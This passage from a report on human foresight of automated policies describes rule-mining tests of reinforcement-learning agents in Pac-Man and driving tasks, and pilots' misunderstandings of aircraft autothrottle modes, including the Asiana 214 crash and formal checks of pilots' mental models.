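2. **Generalising.** A person supplies relations that should hold in the game, such as that turning everything by 90 degrees makes no difference. The program uses them to produce new rules, such as not to go east if there is a wall to the east.
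3. **Testing.** The network plays again, but the program forces it to obey the original rule and its new versions. If the average reward rises significantly, the network had a weakness, because it had not learned to act on the rule in every related situation.

Tappler and colleagues applied this to six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five networks for each. They found weaknesses in all 11 environments. In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the sets of rules revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated sets.

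The driving results are less convincing. Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, but random rule sets did so more often on three of the five tasks, at rates of up to 24%. One of the relations treated left and right lane changes as mirror images, which may not be quite true on a road where traffic keeps to one side. The researchers also counted results with a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Rule sets that made no real difference could pass this test up to 5% of the time by chance, which could account for all of the 5% found on the ordinary highway task.

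Besides finding faults, the rules could improve performance. When the program enforced the most helpful sets of rules together, the average reward on the full-sized Pac-Man level with capsules rose from 1,591 to 2,014. Training the network for twice as long gave 1,552. On a fast version of the highway task, the reward rose from 48 to 194, compared with 74 after extra training. The rules barely helped at a road junction.

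Mined rules can also explain a weakness once the test has found it. In one Pac-Man level, the network had a simple rule against walking north into a wall when there was no food in that direction. The corresponding rule for another direction had six conditions, so the network avoided the same mistake only in much more specific circumstances.

LEGIBLE's results indicate how reliable this kind of prediction is. Each generalised set of rules is a guess that the network handles some related situations badly. Most of these guesses led to no measurable improvement, often perhaps because the network already behaved well in those situations. An expert who read a mined rule and predicted that the network would fail in the mirror-image case would therefore usually have been wrong. LEGIBLE can still find improvements when most of its guesses are wrong, because it tests about a hundred of them for most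 of the environments.

The method is a limited guide to unexpected conditions. It tests the network in the game it was trained on, so the weaknesses it finds are in situations that already occur there. It also discards rules that apply in fewer than 1% of cases, and those rules may cover the rare situations an overseer worries about. Tappler and colleagues wrote the relations themselves, and no driver or Pac-Man player took part. Still, a power-grid dispatcher who knows nothing about neural networks could supply such relations, for example that two identical lines should be interchangeable.

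### How to test outsiders' foresight

In every case here, the people who found the flaw had also developed the method for finding it, so they had a reason to publish a success. None of the papers reports how many suspicious-looking rules turned out to be harmless. Someone who reads a tree with dozens of branches may find several that look wrong. If only one of them leads to a failure, the reader can easily remember that one as a prediction and forget the rest.

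A fair test would give the policy to people who had no part in making it and have them write down their predictions before the conditions change. Such a test could use the HackAtari collection, which by 2025 contained more than 224 altered versions of 33 games. Experimenters could show the policy as a tree to one group of experienced players and a video of it to another, describe ten alterations, and ask which ones would ruin the policy's score.

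The list of changes would have to include some that do no harm. Most alterations in the study by Blüml and colleagues lowered the scores of most policies, so a person who always predicted failure would often be right without reading the policy. Colour changes would be a good choice, because a reader who sees that a tree has no colour among its inputs can predict that repainting the cars in Freeway won't affect it. The prediction would be correct for these trees, since the software reads the objects' positions from the game's memory. If a camera system supplied the positions instead, the same tree might fail, because the new colour could stop the system from recognising a car.

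## What aircraft automation shows about experts and written rules

Airline pilots have worked with written control rules for decades. Engineers write the rules, manuals describe them, and airlines train and test pilots on them. The rules don't come from reinforcement learning, so the evidence applies to readable policies only by analogy. But it covers what skilled people can predict after years of daily work with explicit rules, while the doctors in the sepsis experiments saw their policy in a single session.

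### Modes that change by themselves

An airliner's flight management system can steer the aircraft, make it climb or descend, and set engine power. It operates in **modes**, which are sets of rules for reaching and holding one kind of target, such as a heading or a rate of climb. Pilots select modes and targets, but the system also changes modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or is about to become unsafe. A display in front of each pilot shows the current modes as abbreviations.

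Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how this works during takeoff in a Boeing 737-300. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which control engine power.

1. The pilot pushes the levers forward by hand and presses a button to start the automatic takeoff.
2. The display changes to "N1", and the autothrottle moves the levers to takeoff power. If the pilot pulls them back at this stage, the autothrottle pushes them forward again.
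3. At 64 knots the display changes to "THR HOLD". The autothrottle leaves the levers where they are, and the pilot can now move them freely.

A pilot who abandons the takeoff at 80 knots can pull the thrust levers back and they will stay there, but at 40 knots the pilot also has to disconnect the autothrottle. The autothrottle's mode is part of the state in the closed-loop formula, so a pilot who loses track of it can know every rule and still apply the wrong one.

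### Surprises in ordinary flying

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. They were following up Earl Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience of the aircraft. About 55% of the 757 pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. The 737 pilots gave similar ratings. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so their descriptions of what happened are more useful than the percentages.

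Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its permitted range. The system then switched to another mode to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically.

Another 38 reports concerned the rules for following a planned vertical path. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level at the point where it should have started descending, and it slowed from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out that the old altitude entry was the cause. After they started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

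Another 54 reports were about data entries that were rejected because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The pilots soon mastered the standard procedures and could often describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff, but they had difficulty applying this knowledge to an abandoned takeoff. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can state but doesn't use when it matters.

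Next, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. The researchers chose events to test the difficulties they had already found, and asked questions during quiet parts of the flight.

| What pilots had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Carry out routine tasks, such as changing the route | Fewer than 6 of the 20 had any difficulty |
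| Say how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the displays "N1" and "THR HOLD" during takeoff | 15 missed at least one |
| Say what happens if the selected rate of climb is too high | 11 could not |
| Say how to leave the automatic approach mode | 7 knew no method, and 3 knew all three |

When the researchers asked the 16 pilots directly about the autothrottle, three realised what they had left out. Of the four who answered correctly at once, one thought that disconnecting it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if it stayed connected. This pilot would have received full credit on a test that marked only the action.

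Pilots could also be slow to notice a change. At about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the corresponding marks disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

Experience helped with some of the rules. All six trainees failed the question about the rate of climb, compared with 5 of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots rarely abandon a takeoff, so ordinary flying gives them little chance to discover what they don't know about it. They can also stick to a few familiar methods and avoid the modes they understand least.

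The researchers deliberately looked for weak points, so these failure rates are not estimates for an average flight. The pilots also described how they would abandon the takeoff rather than actually doing it. Some argued later that they could have held the levers back by hand, and in a real cockpit they might have felt the levers moving. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who didn't expect the autothrottle to push the levers forward would be ready to hold them back.

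### The crash of Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a sea wall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) found that a misunderstanding of the autothrottle was an important cause.

The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway. To descend faster, the pilot at the controls selected flight level change, a mode that makes the aircraft climb or descend to a selected altitude. But *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that less than a minute earlier the pilot had selected 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in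 which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change of mode.

The levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the airspeed dropped from 169 to 109 knots. The crew had selected an approach speed of 137. Cox, in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, writes as one of the NTSB's investigators that all three pilots believed the autothrottle should have engaged and kept the aircraft at that speed. They were relying on a feature known as "wake-up". In simplified form, they expected this rule:

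```
If the airspeed is too low for one second, engage and add power.
```

The aircraft followed this one:

```
1. If the autothrottle is in HOLD, leave the power where the pilot set it.
2. Otherwise, if the airspeed is too low for one second, engage and add power.
```

Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could adjust the power without disconnecting the autothrottle. Informa Markets, in a retrospective on the accident, calls the result a paradox: an autothrottle that a pilot has switched off completely will resume controlling the power at low speed, while one that is still connected but in HOLD will not. If the crew had turned off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and kept the speed at 137 knots. The crew did use these switches, but never had both off at the same time.

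The pilot told investigators of being "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far, the pilots' association AOPA reported. Many other 777 pilots did not know about the exception either, Cox writes. Even a test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had misunderstood the similar system on the Boeing 787, according to the news site FlightGlobal. By then, 777s had been using autothrottles for 18 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014).

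Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, said that a reader could piece the logic together from the documents, but the documents did not present it clearly. The training slides left out the exception, and the simulator session demonstrated wake-up only in conditions where it worked. One instructor who had run into the exception several times did teach it to a class that included the accident pilot, but hearing about it once in class was evidently not enough.

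The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew, who had managed the descent badly, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, failed to watch the airspeed and tried to abandon the landing too late. It said the complexity of the automation contributed, as did inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. It also said the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation's logic, and that simpler designs and better training could reduce such errors.

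The accident partly supports the case for readable rules. Anyone who had read the two-line version would have seen that wake-up has an exception. But the first line helps only a pilot who knows that the autothrottle is in HOLD, and the whole crew missed the display that showed it. The pilots could also have saved the aircraft without understanding the rule. Cox points out that the runway was in full view and that 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and someone pushing the levers forward.

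The crew's mistaken belief probably helped to delay them. At the conference Rosenkrans reports on, William Bramble, another investigator, said that people look where they expect to find something, and that the crew expected the autothrottle to control the speed. A wrong prediction about a system can therefore stop people from making the checks that would reveal the error.

### Checking whether a simplified model is good enough

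Pilots can't learn every detail of a flight management system, and don't need to. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that they need to know how the system gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is pursuing. Deciding which details a manual can safely leave out is difficult.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to check this by computer. A lecture on their *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* quotes a pilot whose aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet when a controller cleared it to descend to 24,000. Selecting the new altitude disarmed the function that would have levelled the aircraft off at 27,000. The aircraft kept climbing slowly, with no warning, and had reached 28,500 feet when the controller asked for its altitude.

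The method compares two descriptions, each made up of states and the events that lead from one state to another. One describes the machine itself, and the other, which has fewer states, describes the machine as the pilot understands it. The analyst also specifies which differences matter for the pilot's task. A program starts both descriptions in matching states, applies every possible event to both, and checks for any of those differences.

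In a much simplified 777, for example, the difference that matters is whether the autothrottle will add power if the speed gets too low.

| Event | Pilot's model | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| The autothrottle is controlling the speed | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot disconnects the autothrottle | Yes | Yes, because it wakes up |
| The pilot selects flight level change and pulls the levers to idle | Yes | No, because it is in HOLD |
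| The pilot then turns off both flight directors | Yes | Yes, because it leaves HOLD |

The third row is a mismatch, so the pilot's model is too simple. An engineer could add HOLD to the model that pilots learn, or change the machine so that wake-up always works. The simplification in the first two rows is harmless, because a pilot who only wants to know about low-speed protection can ignore whether the autothrottle is connected. The method also finds controls that the pilot expects to work but do nothing. For example, six of the pilots in the simulator study thought they could leave the approach mode by pressing its button again.

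Simulatability leaves open how much of a system a person can ignore and still predict what matters, and this check gives a precise answer. One could apply it to the summary of a treatment policy that a hospital gives its doctors. But the check needs a model of the machine small enough for a computer to search. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu make the same qualification in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, where they say such proofs apply to an "appropriately scaled" model. The check also needs a correct description of what pilots believe. Even then, it shows only that a pilot who remembered and used the simplified model would not go wrong.

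### Official findings since the crash

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing improve its 777 training and demonstrate when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also called for an expert panel to find out which methods of teaching pilots about automation work best, so the board still considered that question open after decades of automated flight.

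Engineers who design automation also have to predict what pilots will do. The safety assessment for the Boeing 737 MAX made assumptions about how pilots would recognise and react to problems involving MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the nose down. After two crashes, the NTSB found in 2019 that the pilots' responses had not matched those assumptions.

A more recent case resembles the HOLD exception. The FAA's *Autopilot Flight Director System* (2022) warns airlines about takeoffs in which the 777 or 787 had already switched to altitude-hold mode on the ground. On a 777, this can happen if the selected altitude is within 20 feet of the displayed altitude when a pilot turns on the flight director. Just after takeoff, the system shows the pilot a command to point the nose down. One aircraft descended slightly and set off a "Don't Sink" warning. Pressing the takeoff button corrects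 the mode in the air but not on the ground.

The manual describes how altitude hold and the takeoff button behave, but not this combination of the two. The FAA concluded that some pilots may not know about it, but did not consider the problem serious enough to order changes.

### How far the analogy holds

The main objection to applying this evidence to readable policies is that pilots seldom see the complete logic. They learn procedures and read a manual that sometimes describes the rules poorly, so their surprises don't show that people who read a full set of rules would fail to foresee its consequences. A manual might leave out an exception, but someone with the whole of a short decision tree would have every exception in front of them. The altitude-hold case is better evidence because the manual did contain the separate rules. Readers still had to think of combining them, which many people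 in the capture-the-flag experiments also failed to do.

The 737's autothrottle responds differently to the same pull on the levers depending on its mode, so a pilot must know the mode to predict the response. Many learned policies don't have this difficulty. A decision tree that uses only current measurements always gives the same action for the same measurements, so its reader needn't remember what happened earlier. However, a hospital or power grid operator would probably add alarms, limits and manual overrides to a learned policy, and these could introduce modes.

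Written flight rules may also be easier to predict than learned ones, because engineers give each mode a name and a purpose. A pilot can often use these to guess what the mode will do in an unfamiliar case. A threshold in a learned tree may have no purpose that anyone could identify, even by reading the tree.

The Asiana crew were tired and had seconds to act, while an engineer reviewing a tree before approving a policy may have weeks and a simulator. The record is therefore most relevant to supervising a policy and taking over from it. It is also a record of failures. Most pilots in the simulator managed the routine tasks, and the 777 had flown for 18 years without a fatal accident before the Asiana crash, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. Pilots can evidently work safely with rules they only partly understand, at least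 when conditions are familiar and their training covers the common emergencies.

Pilots learn much of what they know about automation through practice. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which pilots estimated that they had learned about 42% of what they knew about these systems by flying with passengers rather than in class. Sixty percent of them needed about three months of such flying to feel fully comfortable with the automation. Doctors or dispatchers who worked with a learned policy could build up similar knowledge, but only while the policy stayed the same. The 737 pilots had trouble with just three slightly different versions of the software, and a newly trained policy could differ from the old one much more.
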